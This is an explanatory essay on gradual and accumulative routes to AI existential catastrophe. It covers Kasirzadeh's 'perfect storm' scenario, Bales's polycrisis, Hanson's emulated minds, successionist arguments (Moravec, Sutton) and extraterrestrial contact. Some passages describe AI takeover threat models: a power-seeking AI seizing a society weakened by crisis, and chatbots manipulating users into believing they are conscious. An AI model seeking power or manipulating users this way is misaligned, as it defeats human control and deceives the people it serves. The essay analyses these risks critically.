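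Some of these measures would be hard to interpret. An executive who approves every AI recommendation within a few seconds would still appear in the statistics as a human decision-maker, and laws can become more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers would also need to distinguish AI that helps people get what they want from AI that replaces their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to do this. One partial test would be to record how often people get their way when they disagree with AIs.

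## Accumulated damage ending in collapse: Kasirzadeh's hypothesis

Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and governments that keep running while people lose influence over them. Harm from AI might also build up until these institutions stop working. Kasirzadeh develops this possibility in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), which contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

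Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity. Kasirzadeh's main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, none of which threatens humanity on its own, wear society down until a further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but together change the climate.

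Kasirzadeh sets the accumulative hypothesis against Ord's view, which she quotes, that any real existential catastrophe has to be "the decisive moment of human history", but the two views are closer than this suggests. Ord is describing the catastrophe itself, and elsewhere he has contrasted nuclear war, a sudden threat, with climate change, a gradual one. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis could also count as a decisive moment. Her claim is mainly about what causes the collapse, and she thinks earlier damage can matter more than the event that finally brings society down.

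If Kasirzadeh is right, people who study AI's everyday harms and people who study extinction are working on parts of the same problem, though they have often treated their subjects as separate. In 2023, for example, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his fears about AI were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious".

### How the same shock can become fatal

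Kasirzadeh relies on systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A resilient system can absorb a shock and keep working, but as it loses resilience, it may approach a threshold beyond which a small disturbance changes the whole system. Feedback, in which an effect acts back on its own cause, can enlarge a disturbance or correct it.

An electricity grid shows how these ideas fit together. Suppose ten power stations share the demand equally, each can supply at most 100 units, and one breaks down.

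| Total demand | Load on each station before | Load on each of the other nine after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 70 | 78 | The lights stay on |
| 890 | 89 | 99 | The lights stay on |
| 920 | 92 | 102 | The whole grid fails |

In the last case, the nine remaining stations are overloaded. When another one shuts down, the load on the other eight rises to 115, and the failures continue until none is left. A single breakdown leads to this collapse once demand passes 900. The shock is the same in every row, but by the last row the grid no longer has the spare capacity to absorb it. Customers would have had no warning, because a breakdown at 890 does them no more harm than one at 700.

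An operator could still save the grid by quickly disconnecting customers who use 30 units, an example of correcting feedback. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. She allows for partial recoveries, but expects society to become less able to correct itself as the damage builds up.

Kate Vredenburgh (2025) gives a real example in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a commentary that draws heavily on Kasirzadeh's paper. During decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so these shortages never led to stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that the banking system could no longer withstand a shock.

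Vredenburgh uses this example to argue against the hope that a bad but survivable accident will frighten people into banning dangerous AI. Such an accident might have that effect if the risk were decisive. But for some accumulative risks, society would absorb every accident until it reached the threshold, and the first accident to cause real alarm might be the one it could not survive.

She also doubts that officials would act out of caution before an accident. Suppose each of a thousand decisions to deploy an AI system adds a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. Each decision's risk looks small next to its benefits, but together the decisions create a risk of about 1 per cent. A rule against serious risks would therefore permit every decision if officials assessed them one at a time, but might forbid the whole series if they assessed them together. Vredenburgh thinks the rule doesn't settle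 which way officials should apply it.

One remedy is to measure resilience directly. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests more, to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. A similar test of the grid might simulate the loss of two stations, revealing a weakness that customers could not see. At a demand of 700, the other eight would carry 88 units each, but at 890 they would need to carry 111.

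Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to monitor different parts of society in this way and share what they find, alongside central controls on the development of superintelligence. It is much harder to say how much spare capacity an electorate's trust in its courts has, and she leaves the setting of thresholds to later work. She answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by saying the complexity is real and makes monitoring more important. That is a good reason to do the research, but the hypothesis will be difficult to test until someone can measure the thresholds, because a long quiet period is consistent with both a robust society and one on the verge of collapse.

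### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices have spread into almost every part of daily life. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms involved.

| Harm | What has happened by 2040 | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI tailors propaganda to each person and adapts it to their reactions | Public debate |
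| Insecurity | Hackers use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories develop deadlier pathogens, and people cannot tell real records and messages from fakes | Infrastructure, safety from disease, and ways of checking facts |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies and dictatorships both watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves | Trust in government |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth | Employment, markets and trade |
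| Rights infringement | AI systems profile people unfairly, and fear discourages dissent | Privacy and the ability to challenge abuses |

Some of these harms reinforce themselves. Citizens resist surveillance, so governments watch them more closely, and people manipulated by AI once become easier to manipulate again. A basic income could have softened job losses, but companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The world economy has also split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and finance.

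The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that cuts electricity across three continents at once. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided and distrustful to help restore order. In the chaos, AI systems that used to make only minor errors make worse ones, disrupting hospitals and communications. Each government is too busy with its own emergency to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

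The failure spreads because each system relies on others that are also failing. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales explains more generally why AI's harms might make one another worse. A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales argues that several of AI's harms would leave society less able to deal with any problem. Inequality can breed unrest, which weakens the state. Responding to one disaster uses up the people and money needed for the next, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities may not notice how bad things have become, and disinformation makes it hard for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. Bales concentrates on how things could go badly and sets aside benefits such as better defences against hackers, so he does not claim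 that such a polycrisis is likely.

The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's scenario is its trigger. She argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but her example is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which is a large one. In the grid example, losing four stations at once would cause a total failure even at a demand of 700, because the other six would need to carry 117 units each. The 2040 attack might similarly have overwhelmed the healthier society of 2025. Kasirzadeh does not compare how the two societies would fare, so she does not show that the collapse depended on the accumulated harms.

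Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), make a related criticism. They share Kasirzadeh's interest in gradual harm but point out that her hypothesis still depends heavily on attackers. They consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

### Whether the collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh writes that recovery from the perfect storm would be extremely difficult and that the collapse might be irreversible, but her story stops before anyone tries to rebuild. To the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover, she replies that today's world is far more connected, as was clear during Covid, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere.

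This explains why a collapse might spread across the world, but not why it would last. For example, the world economy shrank in 2020 but grew again in 2021.

The same point about connections could support a stronger argument for permanence. When the Western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half survived for almost a thousand years and preserved books that other societies later used. After a worldwide collapse, survivors might have no intact society to learn from or trade with. They would also find less coal and oil near the surface than the first industrialists did. But they would have scrap metal and libraries, and they would know that vaccines and electric motors are possible. The disadvantages might therefore delay recovery by centuries without preventing it.

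Even a small yearly chance of recovery adds up over time, just as a small yearly risk of falling does for a regime. If survivors had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a lasting recovery each year, the chance that none had begun within 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that the survivors do not die out first. For survivors never to recover, the yearly chance would have to fall almost to zero.

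Sienicki and Sienicki make it even harder to show that a collapse would be permanent, because their idea of recovery does not require restoring today's institutions or technologies. Survivors would only need enough capacity for a viable human future, which a much smaller and simpler civilisation might have.

### Whether AI would displace anyone

No AI is in charge at the end of the perfect storm. Kasirzadeh does not say how many people survive, but those who do still make whatever decisions are possible. The hackers meant to cause blackouts, but the scenario does not require anyone to have wanted civilisation to end. The AIs might not last long after the collapse, since they need electricity, spare parts and repairs. Many automated systems also fail together in Christiano's breakdown, but there powerful AIs remain and keep seeking influence.

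No other intelligence takes humanity's place in the perfect storm, so it is an ordinary collapse with AI among its causes. Other technologies could contribute in much the same way. The AIs also need not be very capable, since the harm comes from how widely people use them and how much depends on them. Vredenburgh therefore concludes that a technical obstacle that stopped AI from ever becoming superintelligent would protect people from Sable but not from accumulated damage by weaker systems.

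Later writers have extended the term "accumulative" to outcomes in which civilisation does not collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes human enfeeblement and the concentration of power as accumulative risks, although a society could suffer both and keep functioning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to harm that builds up through repeated everyday use of AI, which it distinguishes from existential risk.

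Accumulated damage could still lead to displacement by leaving society too weak to prevent it. Bales describes three ways a polycrisis might end in existential catastrophe, none of them a simple collapse. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme and lasting power, which would not by itself be displacement by AI. People could hand most important decisions to AIs because anyone who refused would fall behind. Or AIs could seize control.

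Bales accepts that a takeover of today's society may be implausible because it would require an AI that was extremely capable and extremely eager for power. A society in crisis would be easier to take over. Its people might fail to recognise the danger or agree on what to do, and its AIs might already hold a lot of power. An attempt would also be less risky for the AI, so even one with a weaker desire for power might try. He adds that concentrated power is easier to capture, which some people think is why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America.

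## Replacement by emulated minds and other successors

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers the possibility that the first machines as capable as humans will be copies of particular human brains, unlike the designed or trained minds that displace people in the stories so far. He calls these copies "ems", short for emulations, and thinks the change could take as little as five years once it starts. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he told MIT IDE that he is describing a future he considers likely, not advocating it.

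### Why copying would lower wages

To make an emulated mind, or em, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. Hanson explains in *Brain emulation economies* (2015) that a good enough em would respond to the world much as the original person does. It could hold a conversation, learn a job, make friends, and feel hope or shame. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and Hanson guesses that it will become possible sometime in the next century.

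An em is a computer file, so anyone with the hardware can copy it. Suppose clients pay $50 an hour for legal work, and running an em lawyer costs $5 an hour in hardware and energy. Each extra copy initially makes a profit of $45 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the fee down to about $5. A human lawyer who needs $15 an hour to live on can't work for that fee.

Ordinary software leaves people plenty to do, but Hanson argues that emulated minds (ems) are so similar to people that an em better than humans at one job would probably be better at nearly all of them.

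The process needs few volunteers, because Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the few hundred most productive people. People who disliked being copied would have few copies, an example of the selection that Hendrycks describes among AIs. A typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human brain. Many would be "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Others would work for what feels to them like a century, which would take about five weeks at that speed.

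According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, most ems would earn just enough to pay for their energy and rent their hardware. A review on Econlib (2016) quotes Hanson's reassurance that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived on about as little. The reviewer thinks such attempts to calm readers backfire.

Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion about wages in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. This has happened for two centuries partly because people choose to have few children, and partly because a couple can have only about one a year and each takes some fifteen years to mature. A copied mind is an adult at once, so a population of copies could double within days. Bostrom adds that a government that guaranteed every copy an income without limiting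 copying would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

### How fast the economy would grow

Hanson divides history into eras, each with its own typical rate of growth. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 1,000 years | 250 times |
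| Industry | About 15 years | 67 times |
| Ems | A month or less | At least 180 times |

Two past transitions are not much of a pattern, but Hanson's paper also gives an economic reason to expect faster growth. Factories today can turn out machines quickly, but nobody can turn out skilled workers quickly, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less. In a standard textbook model, output is

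*K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7,

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 23 per cent (2^0.3 is about 1.23), but doubling machines and workers together doubles it. Factories in an em economy could make both. The economy would then double about as fast as its factories could produce equipment worth as much as themselves, until it ran short of land or raw materials.

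Another Econlib post (2016) objects that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. This is a fair objection to the monthly figure, but less so to the prediction that growth would speed up. Hanson's model explains why a shortage of workers would stop holding growth back, but it doesn't show whether mines, power stations and chip factories could reproduce themselves in a month or would need several years. Even if doubling took several years, the em economy would soon be much larger than the human one.

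### Whether people could keep their property

Hanson expects humans to retire and live comfortably off their investments in the em economy. He says they would be rich collectively and would quickly get richer. Ems would crowd into a few enormous cities, because they could meet over communication lines without causing the traffic jams that limit the size of cities today. This would, "at least for a while", leave the rest of the Earth to humans.

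They could get richer and still lose their place in the economy. Suppose that human wealth grows at a fraction *r* of the economy's rate. After the economy has doubled *n* times, the human share of it has changed by a factor of

2^(*rn*) ÷ 2^*n* = 2^(−(1 − *r*)*n*).

If *r* is 0.9 and the economy doubles twelve times, the share falls to 2^(−1.2), or about 44 per cent of its starting level, because human wealth grows almost 1,800-fold while the economy grows 4,096-fold. After 24 doublings, the share falls to 19 per cent of its starting level. Human wealth could easily lag by this much, since people spend some of their income and, as Millidge argues about owners in any AI economy, they would struggle to get into the best new investments. Twelve doublings would take 180 years at today's pace, but only one year if the economy doubled every month.

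As in the earlier example of wages and land, the smaller share would hurt people only when they bought something scarce. They could afford vastly more factory-made goods, but if land prices kept pace with the economy, they could afford only 44 per cent as much land.

"Collectively" also obscures large differences in wealth, because many people own almost nothing and would have no wages. Hanson recommends making sure in advance that everyone has assets or insurance to cover their needs. Nearly every policyholder would claim at once, so an insurer could pay them all only if it owned assets that became much more valuable when ems arrived, such as hardware firms or land near em cities.

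All of this assumes that ems would respect human property. The best reason to think they would is that ems would retire too. After their careers ended, they would run more slowly and presumably live on their savings, so a law letting workers seize idle owners' wealth would threaten retired ems as well. But ems could pass a law aimed only at biological humans, and governments have often confiscated a minority's property while protecting everyone else's. Human owners would also be slow to defend themselves. If someone took a day to answer a legal notice, an em running 1,000 times faster would experience a wait of nearly three years.

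Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which one kind of being can outcompete another. The losers may run out of resources and die, or they may survive, perhaps in the same numbers, but hold a steadily shrinking share of the world's wealth. Hanson predicts the second, milder outcome for humans. Bostrom questions whether people, or minds like theirs, could hold off faster-growing competitors forever. Hanson doesn't claim that they could, and he told MIT IDE that the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, though he had no idea what.

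The em economy is an example of marginalisation. Humans survive, comfortably at first, but ems make the important decisions, and nobody has to plan this outcome. These ems remember human childhoods and have human feelings, however, so it is debatable whether humanity has been displaced or has only changed its form.

### People who welcome replacement

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought humanity had a good future as machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a world of self-improving machines, the "artificial progeny" of the human race. He also imagined how a living person might join them. A robot surgeon replaces the brain layer by layer with a simulation, and the patient checks at each stage that nothing feels different. Moravec described himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" (quoted in Torres, *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*,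 2023). Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, strongly opposes Moravec's view.

Writers now call this view successionism, and Critch worries about it among AI developers. According to Torres, Google co-founder Larry Page also supports it, because he believes life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form. The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful case in 2017, though he called it speculative. He argued that if the present generation could give the future a much better world with little sacrifice, it would have a strong reason to do so, and that replacing humans with artificial creatures that had better lives might be one way.

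The best-known defender of succession in recent years is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 he gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole and can decide how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
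3. They won't stop at human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AIs or technologically enhanced people will inevitably succeed humans as they are now. The first and last steps of his argument are the weakest. Countries with no common government still managed to ban the chemicals that were depleting the ozone layer. And among humans, intelligence doesn't reliably bring power, though the gap between people and a superintelligence might be too large for that comparison to be useful.

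Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen. To argue that it would be welcome, Sutton compares it to parenthood. He says people do not treat their children "as machines that must be controlled", but guide them and let them grow into their own beings. The comparison assumes that AIs would resemble children in the ways that make parents glad to be outlived. Parents usually share a way of life with their children, and they die of old age, not because their children need their resources.

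Some successionists appeal to physics instead. Followers of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress, argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that people should help this process along. Bostrom had criticised a similar belief that evolution will go on producing good things because it has already produced minds, science and prosperity. He called this the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

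Bostrom replied that progress so far may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, any observers would still live on the remaining planets and see unbroken progress in their past. Even if the progress was not luck, the process behind it might later lead to something worse. The same reply works against accelerationists, because a process can favour efficient machines without favouring anything valuable.

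A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* points out that successionism doesn't have to involve maximising anything. The commenter imagines an improved forest, better than many existing ones, and would gladly see it replace some of them but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value too. Applied to people, this is an argument for adding new kinds of minds but against removing the old kind altogether.

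### Why the idea might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, asks why anyone would find successionism attractive. He thinks its appeal has little to do with whether it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. An ideology that presents the replacement of humanity as noble or inevitable relieves all of this discomfort.

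Kulveit expects people to assemble such an ideology from ideas already in circulation. Contempt for human cruelty makes the loss of humanity seem smaller. The moral language of campaigns against racism can make a preference for humans look like bigotry. Talk of the arc of history makes resistance look pointless, though he points out that genocidal movements have also claimed to understand that arc. Chatbots may also contribute, since a chatbot that persuades users it is conscious and deserves protection will get more of their time and money.

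Commenters replied that this kind of explanation could discredit almost any belief. One mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy worrying about AI because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. Another complained that people who study how ideas spread mostly want a scientific-sounding reason why their opponents are wrong, and rarely make testable predictions.

Kulveit answered that this kind of philosophy is so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position, and so tend to adopt whichever one suits their existing beliefs. He cited as evidence that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind, though Shiller, a philosopher, has argued for something close to them. Kulveit has no data on how many people hold such views or why, so his account is a plausible hypothesis about some of them, and it doesn't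 help decide whether their views are right.

He does offer direct arguments in an appendix. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wants machines to inherit it instead would have to use force or trickery. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then treating it as support for the much bolder claim that the succession likely to happen by default would be good. He thinks humans could become far wiser, individually and collectively, and he would let those wiser people decide whether to hand over the world.

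### Whether the end of the species would be a catastrophe

Torres uses three terms to describe what could happen to humanity:

- Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever.
- Final extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction means that humanity has successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have, such as consciousness.

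If genetically altered "posthumans" arose and the last unaltered people later died out, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. The same would be true if an AI killed everyone to make paperclips, since the AI would succeed humanity. The AI case would also be normative extinction, because an AI that only makes paperclips is a poor successor by almost anyone's standards.

Torres argues that many prominent people who warn of "human extinction" care only about the final and normative kinds, and would accept or even welcome the terminal kind. Some of their definitions support the first part of this claim. Bostrom's "humanity" covers any intelligent life from Earth, while MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause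 Our Extinction*, warns that two people can therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct while one is working to replace *Homo sapiens*. But a broad definition of humanity doesn't commit anyone to welcoming the death of people now alive. MacAskill, for instance, wants to slow the most dangerous phase of AI development.

The 2025 paper also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Equivalence views, as Torres calls them, hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process makes people suffer or die prematurely. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything that would have come later, such as future lives, further scientific progress or the continued existence of the only beings capable of moral choice. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of their supporters oppose killing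 anyone to bring it about.

Equivalence and further-loss views differ on whether it would be bad if an AI used honest arguments to convince everyone not to have children, and humanity died out over 120 years. Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, sees nothing bad in that. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a further-loss theorist, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

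Successors complicate the further-loss view because they might supply what extinction would take away. If the loss consists of future happy lives, digital minds could live such lives in far greater numbers than humans. Torres quotes an estimate of at least 10^58 digital people in the reachable universe, whereas Carl Sagan estimated 500 trillion future humans on Earth. If the loss consists of human music and friendship, a civilisation of ems might continue them, but a civilisation of paperclip makers would not.

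In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, Seth Baum and colleagues (2019) sort possible futures by their course over very long periods. Civilisation might stay roughly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, go through a radical technological transformation or spread into space. They doubt that it could stay as it is for that long, so keeping *Homo sapiens* and its way of life unchanged for ever looks like an unrealistic standard. Their categories can overlap when humanity is replaced. If ems took over, let the last humans starve and then settled the galaxy, the same history would include a transformation, a catastrophe and an expansion into space, and classifying it would not settle whether the expansion made up for the deaths.

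### A rich civilisation with nobody in it

Bostrom describes how a world of emulated minds (ems) like Hanson's might lose its inhabitants without any of them being killed. Ems begin by buying services they used to perform for themselves. An em that needs to do its accounts hires an arithmetic module, a part of another mind trained for the task. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to manage its affairs. More efficient competitors gradually displace ems that insist on doing their own thinking.

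The most efficient arrangement may eventually contain no complete minds, only modules trading with one another. Few people think a company has feelings beyond those of its staff, and a network of modules might have none either. Such a society could be far cleverer and richer than today's and still be what Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society". In *Superintelligence* (2014) he called it "a Disneyland without children". He thinks this world would be worthless because nobody would be there to benefit from it, not because it would be made up of machines.

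Bostrom also considers a less extreme version in which the workers are conscious but have lost everything that makes life enjoyable, because the market rewards only drab, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output. He doubts that art and humour would survive as ways of showing off, the way the peacock's tail has. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copied minds don't need. They could also prove their abilities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, much as lenders now prefer a bank statement to an expensive watch.

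Bostrom says only that he knows no strong reason to rule these outcomes out. His argument depends on whole minds being less efficient than separate modules. Nobody knows whether they are, and he accepts that the modules might work best in bundles about as complex as a human mind. If competition leads this way, he thinks the only remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can change what evolution favors. A singleton would carry the danger Caplan saw in a world government, that nobody could remove a bad one.

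People might not be able to tell whether they had reached a world without conscious beings. A good em behaves as its original did, so it would sincerely claim to be conscious whether or not it was. A few philosophers, most famously John Searle, have argued that running the right program is not enough to produce a mind. If they are right, only the retired humans at the edge of Hanson's world have feelings, and it would become Bostrom's "Disneyland without children" when the last of them died.

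### What has to survive

Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers who discuss extinction use the word "humanity" in many ways without agreeing on what it means. People who disagree about succession often disagree about what has to survive: the species, the lives and choices of people now living, the things humans value, or conscious beings with good lives. The table applies each answer to three futures in which *Homo sapiens* dies out. In Torres's terms, all three are terminal but not final extinctions.

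| What matters most | Everyone chooses to have no children, and conscious machines carry on human ideals | Machines kill everyone, then live happily in ways that humans would find pointless | Everyone chooses to have no children, and machines without feelings carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Living people and their consent | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe, unless someone deceived people about the machines |
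| Human values | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, if those values include experience |
| Conscious welfare | No catastrophe, perhaps a gain | Billions of terrible deaths, but possibly a better future overall | Catastrophe |

Caring about the species for its own sake can look like mere loyalty to a set of genes, and few people would call it a disaster if humans slowly evolved into something else over a million years. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, gives a better reason to care. To value something is partly to want it to last, so someone who values human life has a reason to want it to continue even if something equally good could take its place. Most people feel this way about their friends. This reason seems strong enough to rule out replacing humanity for a small gain, but it gives weaker support to the claim that humans must never change.

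On the second answer, the ethics of succession depend on how it treats people who are alive. Torres reports Finneron-Burns's argument that extinction would not be wrong if it harmed nobody against their will. Unanimous consent would be hard to obtain, though, and a population that shrinks by choice does so slowly. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, eight billion people would take about 47 generations, or some 1,400 years, to fall below 10,000. The kind of economy Hanson describes would change beyond recognition long before then. People would have to live beside their successors for centuries, so a peaceful ending would depend on the machines' patience as well as on human choices.

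Judged by human values, ems look far more promising as successors than most AIs, because they start with those values. But Hanson's ems live under intense competition, and Bostrom's scenario of outsourcers illustrates how quickly such pressure might change them. People also disagree about which values count. Someone who considers self-government essential might regard a happy, artistic civilisation under one machine ruler as a failure.

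Conscious welfare is the answer most favourable to succession. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against theories that give humanity's existence a value beyond the welfare of future lives. If he is right, and artificial minds can have good lives, it is harder to explain why future lives should be human. But a theory that only adds up welfare would approve of killing eight billion people if enough happier machines replaced them, which most people consider monstrous. A theory can avoid this conclusion by forbidding murder whatever the benefits, or by denying that creating extra happy beings makes the world better. Many philosophers do deny that, so they would not count the 10^58 digital people as a reason to replace anyone.

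Even someone who cares only about total welfare has a reason to wait. By the round figure given earlier for the expansion of the universe, a century's delay would lose one part in 100 million of everything now reachable. That loss would be justified if the delay cut the chance of handing the universe to machines that felt nothing by more than one in 100 million, and a century of research into consciousness could plausibly cut it by much more. Sutton would object that nobody has the authority to make everyone wait.

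## Displacement by extraterrestrial intelligence

People build AIs and would make ems by copying human brains, so they have some influence over what both are like. They would have no influence over a civilisation that evolved on another planet. Nobody has found any sign of such a civilisation, so everything written about meeting one is conjecture.

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) collects possible outcomes of contact from scientific papers and science fiction. It defines contact as anything through which extraterrestrials affect humanity, even a radio signal that people overhear.

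| Result for humanity | How it might come about |
|---|---|
| Benefit | People learn that they are not alone, receive scientific or practical help, or defeat an attack and study the captured technology |
| No net effect | The extraterrestrials hide or go unnoticed, or turn out to be useless or a mild nuisance |
| Intended harm, for selfish reasons | They eat, enslave or attack people |
| Intended harm, for the general good | They destroy humanity because it threatens others, or because they could put its resources to better use |
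| Unintended physical harm | They bring a disease or an invasive species, crush people during an unrelated manoeuvre, or lose control of an AI, self-copying probes or a physics experiment |
| Harm through information | A message damages computers, or contact demoralises people so badly that their societies collapse |

Baum and colleagues give no probabilities, and they warn that a long list of harmful outcomes does not make harm likely.

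Baum and colleagues class harm as intended if the extraterrestrials decide to do it, even if they are not hostile. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, aliens demolish the Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. They have nothing against people, but the harm is intended by this definition because they value the bypass more than the planet. Harm would be unintended if a spacecraft crushed humanity by accident, much as people have driven species extinct before realising they were there.

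### Reasons for hostility and restraint

Extraterrestrials would probably be far more advanced than people, who have had radio for only about a century. If civilisations with radio typically last a million years, and humanity met one at a random point in that span, the chance that it had used radio for less time than humanity would be about one in 10,000. Baum and colleagues think humanity would almost certainly lose a war against such a civilisation, so the result of contact would depend mainly on what the extraterrestrials wanted.

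Like an AI ruler, extraterrestrials would probably have no use for slave labour. They probably wouldn't want people as food either, since anyone able to travel between stars should have other ways of making food, and the molecules of life on Earth might not nourish them. In 1966, the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan suggested that extraterrestrials might still keep humans for some odd talent they enjoyed, much as people keep sea lions partly for their ability to balance a ball on their noses.

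More plausible motives for an attack are a desire for the Earth's resources and a fear of what humanity might become. Neither has to be selfish. Baum and colleagues describe "universalist" extraterrestrials, who value something equally wherever it occurs. If they valued lives and could support more of them with the Earth's resources than humanity does, they might kill all humans without being prejudiced against them. If they valued having many civilisations, they might destroy one that seemed likely to overrun the others, and they would have reason to do it before it spread. Baum and colleagues therefore recommend that humanity avoid looking like a rapidly expanding species. They even suggest cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which distant astronomers could detect in the atmosphere, though they accept that there are much stronger reasons to cut them.

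Distance makes a pre-emptive strike harder to justify. Observers 1,000 light years away (a light year is the distance light travels in a year) see the Earth as it was 1,000 years ago, and their weapons would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive, so their information would be at least 2,000 years out of date when the strike landed. This delay might discourage a cautious civilisation, but it might lead a frightened one to attack at the first sign of technology.

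Baum and colleagues also give two reasons to expect restraint. Aggressive civilisations may destroy themselves before they get far, and rapid growth may be impossible to sustain. The second possibility would help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen extraterrestrials when even a modestly more advanced civilisation could have settled the galaxy long ago. Haqq-Misra and Baum proposed this explanation in 2009 as the "Sustainability Solution". On this view, fast-growing civilisations exhaust their resources and collapse, while those that limit their growth survive and have little need to take anyone else's planet.

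The first part of this argument is strong. Suppose a civilisation already uses all the light of its own star, and its energy use grows by 1 per cent a year. After about 2,550 years it would need the output of 100 billion stars, which is a low estimate of the number in the galaxy. By then its ships could have travelled at most 2,550 light years, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so growth at a constant percentage has to stop.

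Baum and colleagues describe a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which spreads as fast as it can without collapsing. It would probably consume the Earth's resources and destroy humanity if humans got in the way. The lack of any visible sign of such a civilisation is only limited evidence against one. If one set out from 10,000 light years away at a tenth of the speed of light, people could see its first settlements about 90,000 years before it arrived. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning would be only about a century.

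### Whether to send messages

Most searches for extraterrestrials only involve listening for signals. Some people have also transmitted messages, which is called METI (messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence), and others want them to stop. The best-known warning came from the physicist Stephen Hawking in a 2010 television series. He suggested that advanced aliens might be nomads looking for planets to conquer, and compared a visit from them to Columbus's arrival in America (Heussner, 2010, *Stephen Hawking*, ABC News). The geographer Jared Diamond had made a similar comparison in 1999, calling astronomers who planned to send signals "naïve, even dangerous".

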